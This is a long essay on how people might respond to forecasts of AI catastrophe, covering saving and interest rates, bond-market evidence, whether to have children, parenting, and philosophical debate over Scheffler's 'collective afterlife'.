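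Shares in AI companies might work as insurance against losing a job to AI, since they could rise when wages fall. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, sets out a model in which investors pay extra for AI shares for this reason. The insurance is incomplete, because ordinary investors can't buy stakes in private AI companies, and it fails if the shares crash for other reasons. Mowshowitz objected that buying shares in a company that needs money helps it build dangerous systems faster.

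Much of the rest of Levin's list is easier to judge by asking what happens if his forecast is wrong. Copying irreplaceable files to a drive that is not connected to the internet takes little time or money. Spending more time with grandparents, making friends and becoming kinder are worthwhile with or without AI. He also advises against motorcycles and heavy drinking, because a young person who dies now might lose far more than the usual fifty years if medicine improves. People already have good reason to avoid those risks, and the forecast strengthens it. Other items depend more on the forecast. He says that patients should read a doctor's "never" as "not for 5-20 years", and that people can worry less about the environment because AI will provide better tools for repairing it. Anyone who relies on those predictions could lose a lot if they come true late.

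Other writers fall outside this range. One essayist, who thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within twenty years, has decided never to buy another pair of winter boots. The essayist argues that buying a house, taking a long degree and investing for retirement all make much less sense if superintelligence is ten years away. Yet a 50% risk over twenty years is a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year. By the formula above, the essayist should spend about 6.2% of lifetime wealth this year instead of 3.6%, which still leaves most of it for later. The risk is also a weak reason to give up boots, since they repay their cost within a few winters.

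At the other extreme, a forum post claims that AI risk should hardly change anyone's life plan. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 10%, which the post cuts to 2%, arguing that detailed forecasts of the far future usually fail. It then compares this with an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash (about 1%) or of cancer (about 14%). A reader replied that this argument applies only if the risk is low. But the post's advice holds even at Ord's 10%. Spread over a century, that is a risk of about 0.1% a year, which raises first-year spending from 3.6% of lifetime wealth to 3.7%. The conclusion fails only for people who expect most of the danger within their own working lives.

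Specific career tips go out of date quickly. In 2023 Mowshowitz suggested learning to code, but some software engineers now miss coding because AI does it for them. His more general advice has lasted better. He told people to consider AI when choosing a new career but not to abandon a job over it, and to stay healthy and solvent enough to change direction. Some readers will want to change careers to reduce the danger, a choice that involves duty as well as prudence.

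### Do interest rates reveal what investors expect?

If fear of extinction is a reason to save less, it should lead everyone who shares it to save less, and the effect should appear in interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this idea to forecast AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect to die soon have little use for savings. People who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save, and may want to borrow against their future income. Either way there is less money to lend, so borrowers must pay more for it. Expecting either extinction or explosive economic growth should therefore raise real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation).

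A textbook equation called the Ramsey rule shows how much AI could raise the real interest rate. The rule is r = ρ + g/σ, where r is the market's real interest rate (not the personal discount rate in the worked example), ρ is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1%, g at 1% and σ at 1, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, as a few economists think possible, the rate would be 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ, as in the personal calculation, so a danger of 10% a decade should add about one percentage point to the rate.

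When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in early 2023, real interest rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the markets were badly wrong. In support of the theory, they found that higher real rates had tended to precede faster growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. That evidence concerns ordinary growth, and whether markets can price the risk of human extinction correctly has never been tested.

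Markets might also misjudge the risk of extinction because it is hard to profit from being right about it. An investor who bets on a growth boom can collect the winnings, but one who bets on extinction can collect only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. Mowshowitz thought counting on that was a poor plan. It is also unclear whether frightened people save much less, since fear of nuclear war seems to have had only a small effect on saving.

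Other objections concern growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mostly brings new goods, such as treatments for ageing, people may want money later as much as they do now. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, and also that greater uncertainty about future income makes people save more. But they maintain that a higher risk of death raises real interest rates in every standard model.

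Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, made a more damaging objection, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI automates most human work and growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains can go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares, while people who depend on wages have reason to save for harder times. If investors expect some chance of extinction and some chance of mass job loss, the effects on interest rates could cancel out, leaving rates that look normal.

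Economists have also studied how bond yields respond to AI news. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets, and it falls when more people want the bond. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Under Chow and colleagues' theory, yields should have risen if the new models made people expect a catastrophe or an economic boom.

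The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* compares 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 with 5,000 sets of dates drawn at random from the same years. Fewer than one random set in a hundred produced a change in ten-year yields as extreme as the real one over the three weeks before and after a release. The evidence was weaker over six weeks on either side. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, so investors seem to have been reacting to progress in AI.

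Investors' reasons are much harder to infer. We can't tell from bond prices whether they feared extinction or hoped for limitless abundance, because money would be useless after either. Under Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release led investors either to expect slower growth or to lower the yearly chance they gave those two extremes by about 0.1 percentage points. Over thirty releases, those reductions would total 2.9 points, so investors would need to have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, unless their hopes or fears grew again between releases. Andrews and Farboodi consider the figures surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, including Maresca's.

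One of those explanations is that AI makes the American government a safer borrower. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more, because tax revenue would rise much faster than spending. Investors would then accept lower yields on it. If investors had come to see the government as safer, the price of insurance against its default should also have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in it.

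*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models that anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around the release of open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Since the two kinds of model use similar technology, it would be strange for closed models to calm fears of extinction and open ones to raise them by the same amount, though some people do think open models are more dangerous. Investors may have been thinking about who would profit, or the dates may have coincided with other news.

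Yields were no longer low by 2026. In August 2026, Hindustan Times' *Governments are making a dangerous bet on the AI boom* reported that thirty-year yields in America, Britain, France and Japan were near their highest since the financial crisis of 2007–09. In October, The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* reported that ten-year American yields had recently reached their highest in more than two decades. A reader relying only on Chow and colleagues might conclude that investors had begun to expect AI to cause either catastrophe or rapid growth.

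The rise in interest rates has plainer explanations than fear of extinction. Inflation was high, governments were borrowing heavily, and large companies had sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds that year, many of them to pay for data centres. AI may well have pushed rates up by using so much capital, but that could happen without anyone expecting extinction. Even this effect is disputed. Ten-year yields fell by 0.17 percentage points in one October week when AI shares dropped, which suggests a link. But when AI shares fell again in early November, yields barely moved. Brooks (2026) took this as evidence that government deficits were to blame, in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear than the AI fallout* (2026) reported that by 12 November yields were rising on fears that the Federal Reserve would raise rates to slow inflation.

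An extinction risk of 1% a year would add only about one percentage point to real interest rates, and deficits, inflation and changes in saving could easily hide that. A risk of 50% a decade would add about seven points and probably push ten-year American yields above 10%, a level they last reached in the 1980s. Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors as a group do not think the risk is that high, but a saver can't use them to tell whether it is closer to 0.07% a year or 1%.

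## Should the risk count against having children?

Someone who misjudges the danger from AI and saves too little mainly hurts themselves, but having a child exposes another person to that danger and can't be undone. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes mothers who read the September warnings and feared for the children they already had. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who has warned about AI for years, told Shammas that he has no children, partly because he worries about what will happen if people lose control of AI.

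People might count the risk from AI against having children for several reasons. The child might die young, or might live through something worse than death. The parents might find it unbearable to love someone they can't protect, or might want to spend their time preventing the catastrophe. A birth also affects other people. But AI might also give the child a longer and better life than anyone has had so far, which is a reason in favor of having children.

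### How long might the child live?

Suppose the risk of extinction stays constant and a child would otherwise live to eighty.

| Chance of extinction per decade | Chance that it kills the child before eighteen | Average length of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1% | 78 years |
| 10% | 17% | 54 years |
| 50% | 71% | 14 years |

Even if the risk is 10% a decade, roughly Hubinger and Coxon's figure, the average lifespan of a child born now is well above world life expectancy in 1900, which was a little over thirty. If the risk is instead 10% in total, all within the next three years, the average is about 72.

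By their own estimates, then, most people who worry about AI can expect to see a child grow up. In one online exchange, a man who put the chance of doom at about two-thirds wrote that AI would stop him from raising a family. A critic replied that he should say he didn't want a family, because he had a better than 90% chance of raising one if he tried. The critic, it turned out, put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at about 1%. Much of their disagreement was about the forecast, though it had seemed to be about ethics.

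### Is a short, good life worth starting?

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, the American writer Julia Wise argues that someone who will have a reasonably happy life is better off living it, even if it ends early, than never being born. She believes most children enjoy life overall by about age one, so even five or ten more years would be very worthwhile for hers. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

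Wise admits there is little good data on how happy children are. Her children's answer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only people who exist can be asked. But it still counts against the idea that a short life must be bad for the person who lives it.

People who share her view often point out that about half of all children once died before adulthood. The risk of extinction would have to be about 32% a decade to give a child today the same odds of reaching eighteen. If those odds made it wrong to have a child, nearly all parents before the industrial age did wrong.

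Past practice doesn't prove that they were right, though. People have accepted many things for centuries that their descendants condemn. Parents then also had much less choice about having children. They had few reliable ways to prevent pregnancy, many wives could not refuse their husbands, and families needed children to work and to support their parents in old age. What people did under that pressure tells us little about what they would have thought right if they had been free to choose.

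The argument works better as a judgement about the children. Few people think it would have been better if a girl who died of measles at seven in 1750 had never lived. Her death was sad because her life was worth having and she lost the rest of it. If that is true, it is hard to see why it would not also be true of a girl born in 2027 who dies at seven because of AI.

### The case for declining

People who decline to have children because of AI can accept all of this and still object to what the parents do. They argue that conceiving a child imposes a danger on someone who can't consent, in return for benefits that this person would not have missed if never born. A couple who stay childless deprive nobody, because no one is waiting to exist.

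The philosopher Seana Shiffrin illustrated this kind of complaint with a rich man who drops gold from a plane onto people below, breaking one person's arm. The injured person may be glad of the gold on balance, but can still object that the man had no right to take that risk with someone else's body when nobody needed rescuing.

Some people who decide against having children because of AI risk compare themselves to a couple who learn that any child of theirs will probably die of a genetic disease at three. Such a couple can reasonably say that they can't have children, even though they could conceive. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within five years feels that they are in the same position. They may also imagine a ten-year-old finding out that his parents never expected him to grow up, and feeling that they had played a cruel joke on him.

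The trouble with Shiffrin's argument is that it applies to every birth, since every child will suffer and eventually die. Anyone who uses it only against births under the threat of AI must explain why this danger is different from cancer, war and car crashes. A very high risk might be different, but a risk of 1% or 10% over a decade is harder to distinguish from those dangers.

The comparison with genetic disease is also imperfect. A child with a fatal illness usually suffers before dying and sees other children grow up. Extinction might come with little warning, and the other children would die too. The child would lose as many years of life but would be spared much of what makes the disease terrible.

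A child can't complain that the parents should have given them a longer life. As the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out, a couple who conceive at a different time have a different child, so this child's only alternative was not to exist. Parfit still thought that people who could give a child a better start by waiting had a reason to wait. A 28-year-old couple who expect the danger from AI to pass or become clearer by 2031 might put off having children for that reason, but a 39-year-old woman may not have that option.

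### The procreative asymmetry

Most people think that creating a child certain to live in constant agony would be wrong because of the child's suffering. Yet few think a couple do wrong by choosing not to have a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreative asymmetry. Jan Narveson defended it by arguing that morality is about making people happy and is neutral about adding happy people to the world.

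It is hard to find a principle that supports both judgements. If a child's future misery is a reason not to create the child, the child's future happiness seems to be a reason to go ahead. Some utilitarians accept that there is a moral reason to have happy children, though other considerations may outweigh it. The South African philosopher David Benatar instead holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone misses it. He concludes that it is always wrong to have children.

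Many people who accept the asymmetry want to avoid Benatar's conclusion. If misery counted against creating someone and happiness counted for nothing, even a tiny chance of a miserable life would be enough to rule out having a child, and every child has such a chance. To avoid this conclusion, the philosopher Jeff McMahan has suggested that the good things in a life can offset the bad things in it without giving anyone a reason to create that life.

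On that version, the prospect of extinction alone is no reason, for the child's sake, to remain childless, because ten happy years contain more good than bad even if they end too soon. The hope that AI will bring a wonderful future is also no reason to have a child, and can only help offset the possible harms.

The possibility of a fate worse than death could change the answer. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of living ten good years, a 0.1% chance of a horrible existence prolonged by an AI system, and otherwise lives eighty good years. On average, the child can expect about 73 good years. The horrible existence would outweigh them only if it were as bad as about 73,000 good years are good. No ordinary human misfortune comes close to that, but someone who imagines thousands of years of torture may think it would be bad enough.

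Wise says she hasn't properly thought this question through and that people who are undecided about children should think about it more. A few researchers consider futures with extreme suffering about as likely as extinction, but many others think them far less likely. The estimates are hard to compare because they often include suffering by software or by wild animals on other planets, which would be terrible but would not happen to a child born next year. The possibility of extreme suffering is a stronger reason than extinction to remain childless, but the evidence for it is much weaker. If the probability is tiny and matters only because the suffering would be so great, the reasoning has the same flaw as Pascal's mugging.

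### The parents' lives and other people's

Some people would choose not to have children to spare themselves distress. A parent who expects a catastrophe may spend years feeling helpless to protect a child, and nobody has a duty to an unborn child to accept that. Others would suffer more from regret at not having children than from the fear, especially if the catastrophe never came.

Parents also have less time to work on making AI safer. Wise thinks people may reasonably put that work ahead of a family, or choose a family even if their work suffers. She doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, especially in the case of mothers. But she thinks it would be corrosive if people in the field saw childlessness as proof of dedication. The conflict mainly affects researchers whose work might reduce the danger, since most people would not spend the extra hours on AI safety.

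One couple's decision to have a child probably has little effect on everyone else. One more baby doesn't make AI more dangerous, and a child born in 2027 will be too young to help if an AI crisis comes in 2032. If AI does not kill everyone, that child may later help to support an ageing population. Humanity would die out even without AI if every couple refused to have children, but one couple's refusal would not cause that.

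### What fears about the climate have done to birth rates

Researchers have studied a similar hesitation over climate change. *Climate change, mental health, and reproductive decision-making* (Dillarstone, 2023) reviewed studies, mostly from richer countries, and found that people more concerned about climate change typically wanted fewer children or none. In Hickman and colleagues' survey of young people, about four in ten said climate change made them hesitant to have children.

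The demographer Elena Bastianelli studied people aged 18 to 40 in Finland, Estonia and Sweden. According to Population Europe, those who were very worried about the climate intended to have fewer children, mainly because more of the childless people among them wanted none. The link varies in strength, and *The association between women’s climate change anxiety, awareness of maternal–fetal health impacts* (2026) reports only a weak relationship between climate anxiety and wanting to avoid pregnancy. The evidence also leaves out much of the world. Only one of the 33 studies on having children covered in *From conception to care* (2025) represents Africa.

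People's intentions about having children can change before they act on them. For *Pregnancy intentions of young women in Canada*, researchers interviewed seven women aged 18 to 25. Two said that climate change alone was enough to stop them having children. One participant said she might reconsider if governments around the world passed and enforced new climate policies.

Records of actual births show a weaker pattern. Peters, Striessnig and colleagues (2025), in *Too worried about the environment to have children?*, followed 6,730 initially childless Germans through yearly surveys between 1984 and 2020. People who said they were very concerned about the environment had a first child at a rate about 7% lower than others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Among those born before 1970, the rate was 23% lower, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but later generations showed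 no such gap. The survey question mentioned only "the protection of the environment", so people could be very concerned about acid rain, for example, without expecting a catastrophe.

Other studies have linked people's outlook to whether they have children. Peters and colleagues cite a British study in which people unconcerned about the environment were more likely to become parents over the next six years. They also cite a study in which people who expected the next generation to have a worse future were less likely to become parents. Expecting a worse future is closer to the fear about AI than environmental concern is.

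News coverage might also matter. In *Climate change narratives and first birth in the UK*, Weychert, Vignoli and colleagues (2026) matched monthly counts of climate articles in The Guardian and The Sun with survey records of 3,245 women. Heavier coverage made no clear difference to first births overall. But among women who wanted to do more for the environment, those exposed to heavy coverage were about 60% less likely to have a first child than those exposed to little. This was one of several comparisons in a preliminary paper. The Guardian also published far more about the climate than The Sun, so the result may partly reflect differences between the two newspapers' readers.

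Even firm findings about how climate change affects decisions to have children would apply only partly to AI. Some people avoid having children because each extra person adds to emissions, and Cosmos, an Australian science magazine, reports that others describe their choice as a "climate strike". In Zambia and Ethiopia, people who wanted fewer children worried about feeding them as harvests declined. A fear that AI will kill everyone involves neither emissions nor harvests. Fear for the child's future also applies to AI, and it might have a stronger effect there because the harm is predicted to come sooner. But someone who fears AI may also hope that it will cure diseases, and few people hope for anything comparable from a warmer climate.

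As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether fear of AI changes how many children people want or have. Birth records can't show any effect of the September warnings yet, because a baby conceived that month is due in June 2027.

### Bringing up the children already here

People who are already parents have to work out how to live with the fear. Molly Kinder, who founded an organisation on AI's effects on jobs, read the warnings just after hugging her four-year-old goodbye. She told Shammas that she "immediately reacted to it as a mother". But having children may not make people much more afraid of the future. Peters and colleagues found that German parents seemed more worried about the environment than childless people, but put this down mostly to other differences between the two groups.

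Parents have responded in different ways. Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia with a three-year-old son, told Shammas that the danger is a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind. She tries to focus on her son rather than on what might happen. A therapist from North Carolina went to Washington with the campaign group Pause AI US, showed congressional staff a photograph of her sixteen-year-old daughter, and ended every meeting in tears. Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, would rather deal with the harm technology already does to children's education and mental health.

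What to tell a child depends on what the child has heard. Bernard and McNall (2026), in *Let’s have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, suggest first asking, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?" They argue that an adult who only says "Don't worry about it" teaches the child to take the worry elsewhere. McNall's organisation supplies schools with programmes of this kind, and the article gives no trial results. Still, asking first does no harm, and the real worry may be small enough to answer.

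Telling children too much can also do harm. The writer in The American Conservative, whose teachers described radiation sickness and parents dying in front of their children, thought it would be a miracle to reach the age of ten. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would not hide the danger from his children but sees no use in stressing that they may not grow up. Wise says little about AI to her children, one of whom used to check the window for asteroids after learning about the dinosaurs. She thinks they worry more about pandas losing their habitat than about AI. Clever reassurance may not help much either. When one father told his eight-year-old that humans would definitely not go extinct in the child's lifetime, because humans weren't extinct if the child was alive, the child said that this didn't make it any better.

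Wise has made modest changes to family life, such as getting kittens and taking more trips, even when the children miss school. The children still attend school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they would not be happier at home. If AI turns out to be harmless, they will lose little from having missed a week of lessons but could lose a great deal from having missed an education.

It is harder to know what to prepare children for. Wise compares today's parents to people in 1750 who trained their children as blacksmiths and shoemakers before the factories came. But she says it would have been a mistake to stop teaching those trades in 1750, because factories took a long time to replace them. Some parents she knows encourage their children to play with AI to get used to it. She is more hesitant because she fears a child might fall in love with a chatbot or come to depend on it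 in some other strange way. A friend of hers suggests that children shouldn't build their idea of themselves too much around a future career, which would also be good advice for a child who later loses an ordinary job in middle age.

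## Would life lose its point if humanity were about to end?

Parents usually expect their children to outlive them, and people without children also assume that somebody will be around after they die. In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what people care about depends on this assumption. He uses the term "collective afterlife" for the continued existence of other people after one's own death. He doesn't believe in a personal afterlife, and his argument is mainly about people who don't either. The lectures were published as the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), with replies by four other philosophers.

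### Two imagined endings

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, a woman learns that she will live a full life but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after she dies. Scheffler thinks hardly anyone in her position would be indifferent, and that most would feel deep dismay and lose interest in some of the things they do. He thinks few would decide whether to be sorry by weighing the end of love and happiness against the end of torture and injustice.

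Cancer research is his main example. A cure may take decades to find, and its value lies mostly in the patients it would help afterwards. The asteroid makes a cure less likely and leaves almost nobody to benefit from it. A researcher's own death doesn't have this effect. Many scientists happily work towards cures they don't expect to see, because someone else can finish the work.

Some of the woman's dismay would come from knowing that her friends and family will die violently. Scheffler removes this source of dismay with the infertility scenario, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), where nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can live out a normal life, but no one will be born after them. In the novel most people become apathetic. They lavish attention on dolls and pets, and the government opens pornography shops because even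 sex has lost its appeal.

Scheffler conjectures that if humanity were about to end, people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about how they went. He suggests this might even affect reading a novel or eating an excellent meal, because people may unknowingly think of a good life as part of a chain of generations.

Scheffler then compares this with ordinary mortality. Almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century, yet world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it. In the infertile world the same people die at the same ages, and the only difference is that nobody comes after them. Scheffler concludes that if this would be a catastrophe, then in one respect the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love. He means that our ability to care about other things depends more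 on the strangers' survival, not that most people would do more to save strangers than to save themselves.

Scheffler predicts that people would lose heart if humanity were about to end, suggests that this reaction would be justified, and draws lessons from it about what it is to value something. Someone could accept the prediction but deny that the reaction would be justified, since people can lose heart for bad reasons.

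Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being who offers to make things matter again to people who know that humanity is about to end. The being can either give humanity a future or hand out a drug that makes people falsely believe it has one. Most people would think the drug a poor substitute. This suggests they believe the value of their activities depends on humanity actually having a future, not just on their confidence that it does. Scheffler admits that they could be wrong. He finds it implausible that they are wrong about cancer research but is less sure about scholarship.

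### Would people lose heart?

A novel is weak support for a prediction about human behaviour. Hiller (2023) points out in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that James's characters hoard goods because they know that no younger people will look after them in old age. Hoarding would damage a society whatever its members felt about the distant future. In the 2006 film version, rival factions keep fighting even after a baby is born. Scheffler answers the problem of old age by imagining robots that would care for the last generation. He is confident that people would still see their situation as a catastrophe, but his only evidence is his expectation that readers will agree.

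Susan Wolf, one of the philosophers who replied in the book, expects people to recover. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she accepts that news of the end would be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it" and go on creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping each other.

History partly supports her. Many Americans feared a world war in the early 1980s but still went to work and raised families. In a much older example from the review, many biblical writers thought human life might end soon, or that nobody could know when it would, but still insisted on compassion and help for people in distress.

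Neither example is close to Scheffler's case, though. Probably few of those Americans were certain that a war would come and kill everyone. Religious believers expected God to judge them, which gave them a reason to behave well that Scheffler's readers lack. Hiller recommends that philosophers work with social scientists on such questions, but experiments on how bad people judge extinction to be can't show whether they would stop making music.

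### Would they be right to lose heart?

Harry Frankfurt, another of the four, argued that people could go on valuing whatever they value for its own sake. A composer may find it enormously satisfying to write a string quartet, even if nobody will be alive to hear it a month after the composer's death.

In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler replies that people can value an activity such as philosophy without seeing much point in producing more of it. He imagines Frankfurt on a desert island that will sink soon after his death, with a quill and a scroll but no hope of a reader. Altshuler doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write his reply to Scheffler, because writing is hard work and part of its satisfaction comes from having an audience.

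The island is a poor comparison, however, because Frankfurt would have no readers at all there, whereas a composer in the infertile world could still fill a concert hall. Altshuler suspects that artists also need later approval, to show that their work was more than a fad. That may be true of ambitious composers, but such approval probably doesn't matter much to someone who sings in a choir.

In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Travis Timmerman imagines Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the organisers have banned photographs. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much. Scheffler could say that her work has lost some of its value because the tradition of sculpture will die out. Timmerman thinks Alice would be mistaken to agree, though he allows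 that reasonable people may differ. Much of ordinary life, such as a nurse's shift or a dinner with friends, also does nearly all its good within a day.

Timmerman also argues that most people are not like the cancer researcher, because the most common jobs in America, at every level of income, seem to serve people who already exist. Those who did lose a worthwhile project could often find another. Frightened people would need therapists, and more couples might want to adopt. Wolf suggests that people might find a new solidarity because everyone would be in the same position. Above all, money and effort now spent on the distant future could go to people in extreme poverty. Timmerman thinks someone with a moderate income to spare can save hundreds of lives that way, while a cancer researcher who resigns would probably be replaced by someone who does about as well.

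Timmerman's argument is more convincing as a reply to the idea that nothing would be worth doing than as a case that people would be no worse off. Extreme poverty already exists, so the end of humanity would not create the chance to relieve it. A doctor who has spent twenty years on one disease can't easily become equally devoted to something else. He also assumes that society holds together and that most people have many years left to change direction.

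He thinks a last generation could have good lives and still have reason to grieve for humanity's future. He describes a family who study art for years before a trip to Paris, only for the Louvre to burn down the night before their visit. They take bicycle tours instead and have a better holiday than they expected, but they are still right to be sad about the Louvre. Would-be parents in the infertile world would likewise have lost something they had planned their lives around, and everyone would have reason to regret that the world will contain far less good than they had expected.

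Seana Shiffrin broadly accepted Scheffler's conjecture but explained people's dismay at humanity's end differently. According to the online reading notes *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she thought people would mourn the end of the human practice of valuing things more than the loss of their own projects. A stamp collector might not mind if later generations preferred another hobby, but she might be horrified that nobody would be left to care about anything. This explains why people with no long-term projects might also be dismayed. But even if people will eventually stop valuing things, that doesn't show that anyone is wrong to value things now.

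How humanity ends may matter too. Timmerman, citing Jens Johansson's article on the importance of a good ending, suggests that a last generation might try to give civilisation one. People with decades of notice could finish what they had started and look after one another. The asteroid, by contrast, would kill the survivors suddenly, many of them young. Some of the horror of the doomsday scenario may therefore come from the violence of the ending, and that part of the horror is little evidence of whether life needs an endless line of successors.

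### How much different projects need a future

People disagree about Scheffler's conjecture partly because they have different activities in mind. His exceptions include relief from severe pain, which would matter as much as ever, and probably friendship. He is less sure about friendship because friends usually share other interests, which might lose their appeal.

| Project | What it needs from people not yet born | What it would still offer a last generation |
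|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | Most of the patients it could help | Treatments that come in time for people now alive |
| Building a cathedral over centuries | Builders to finish it and worshippers to use it | Finished parts, and pleasure in the craft |
| Keeping a language alive | Children to learn it | Conversation among its speakers |
| Composing music | Later audiences and musicians | The music, and listeners now alive |
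| Friendship | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Relieving pain | Nothing | Everything |

Few projects depend entirely on the future for their value. Construction of Cologne Cathedral began in 1248 and finished in 1880, but worshippers were using the choir by 1322. A mason who died in 1300 had also earned a living and might have enjoyed carving stone. If humanity had ended in 1400, his work would have achieved much less than he hoped, but it would not have been pointless.

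Some projects might even gain importance. Altshuler notes that protecting rhinoceroses from people would make good sense in the infertile world, because the rhinoceroses could outlive humanity. It would make much less sense before an asteroid strike that would kill the rhinoceroses too.

Scheffler observes that the end of humanity can't make it pointless to put a hotel on a Monopoly board, since that was already pointless outside the game. People might still lose interest in games, though. They enjoy games partly as a rest from things that really matter, and they may find that rest less welcome if they feel that nothing matters.

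The French existentialist philosopher Simone de Beauvoir thought that all projects depend on other people. In her early work, as Altshuler (2020) describes it in *The Significance of Future Generations*, every finished project seems futile to the person who finished it, because she must then choose another. It keeps its meaning if other people can use it as a starting point for their own projects. An engineer, for example, builds a bridge hoping that people will cross it. They may refuse, and Beauvoir accepted this risk of failure as part of acting. A bridge that only the engineer's contemporaries could cross would still keep its meaning in this sense, though not for as long as she might wish.

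### Do strangers matter more than one's own survival?

In *After the Meteor Strike*, Srinivasan raises a natural doubt about Scheffler's most surprising conclusion, on the grounds that concern for humankind in general seems too faint to outweigh self-love. Wolf and Frankfurt similarly objected that if people need successors to enjoy their own lives, they want successors for self-interested reasons. Scheffler replied that it matters little whether anyone calls this egoism, because it would be remarkable enough if people depended so heavily on strangers.

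Mark Johnston, who reviewed Scheffler's book for Boston Review, accepted that people might depend on a human future but denied that this made the future more important to them than their families. He argued that the Big Bang was also necessary for everything anyone values, yet nobody loves it more than their children. Scheffler had anticipated a similar objection and replied that oxygen is necessary too, but people want humanity to continue for its own sake and would see its end as a reason for other things to matter less. This reply explains how humanity differs from oxygen, but it doesn't show that humanity's survival matters more than the survival of one's own child.

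Hiller found a mistake in the comparison itself. Imagine a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples and a dozen oranges, either of which would keep her alive. If the apples rot, she can live on the oranges, but if the oranges then rot too, she dies. This doesn't show that oranges matter more than apples, because she could have lost the oranges first. People in the infertile world will both die and have no successors. Their despair shows that losing both is terrible, but not which loss is worse. A fair test would include a world in which people now alive live indefinitely and nobody new is born, and many people might prefer that world to ours.

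Altshuler adds that people choose their projects knowing that they will die, so it is no surprise that their own mortality doesn't ruin those projects. He suggests imagining immortals who are halfway through exploring the universe when they discover that they have only a few decades left. They might be as demoralised as anyone in James's novel.

Johnston proposed a more direct test, in which everyone you love is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can save them, but if you do, humanity will end after they have died natural deaths. He thought even this was not quite fair, because future people would greatly outnumber the prisoners, and he was unsure how he would choose in a better-matched case.

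Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, suggested a choice between dying sooner while humanity continues for a long time, and living to an old age but having humanity die when you do. Scheffler had already said that he would rather die early than live on as the last human, but he admitted that this was largely because a life alone would hardly be worth living. Kolodny's version removes the loneliness, so anyone who still chooses to die sooner must care about humanity for some other reason.

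In his chapter, Kolodny questioned whether the fear of death is as selfish as this comparison assumes. The online notes *Kolodny, Niko* (2014) report that he separated the fear of missing out on future goods from the fear of being extinguished. Scheffler thinks people fear being extinguished even though living forever would be no better for them. In Kolodny's view, this fear can't be selfish in the ordinary way because it isn't about losing something good. If he is right, treating fear of one's own death as self-interest and then weighing it against concern for others is misleading.

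Altshuler went further and argued that concern for the collective afterlife is a concern for personal survival. People want to leave traces of themselves, such as children or books. On Derek Parfit's theory, a person's survival consists of links between mental states, such as memories and intentions. Some of these links continue after death, for instance when a reader thinks about a dead author's idea. The author survives to that extent, but only if there are readers. Altshuler added that people who reject the theory may still be moved by the hope behind it.

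This explains fairly well why an artist wants a later audience, but less well why someone would want people to exist a thousand years from now, when every trace of her will be gone. By 2020 Altshuler himself agreed that Scheffler would be right to deny that people care about future generations only for the sake of their own immortality.

Frankfurt's simpler explanation is that natural selection has given people a desire for the species to continue. That may be true, but the desire is still real, just as parents' love for their children is real even if evolution explains it.

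### Why the death of the Sun troubles almost no one

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His doctor tells him this won't happen for billions of years. In *Thought experiment 13*, David Edmonds (2025) makes the same point about the Sun. He believes the scientists who say it will run out of fuel in a few billion years, but he carries on writing his article. It may seem strange that a certain but distant end ruins nothing, if an end thirty days after one's death would ruin so much.

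Scheffler tentatively answers that people can't fit billions of years into their everyday judgements about what matters. This would explain why Alvy seems funny, but it doesn't rule out that he is right and everyone else lacks imagination.

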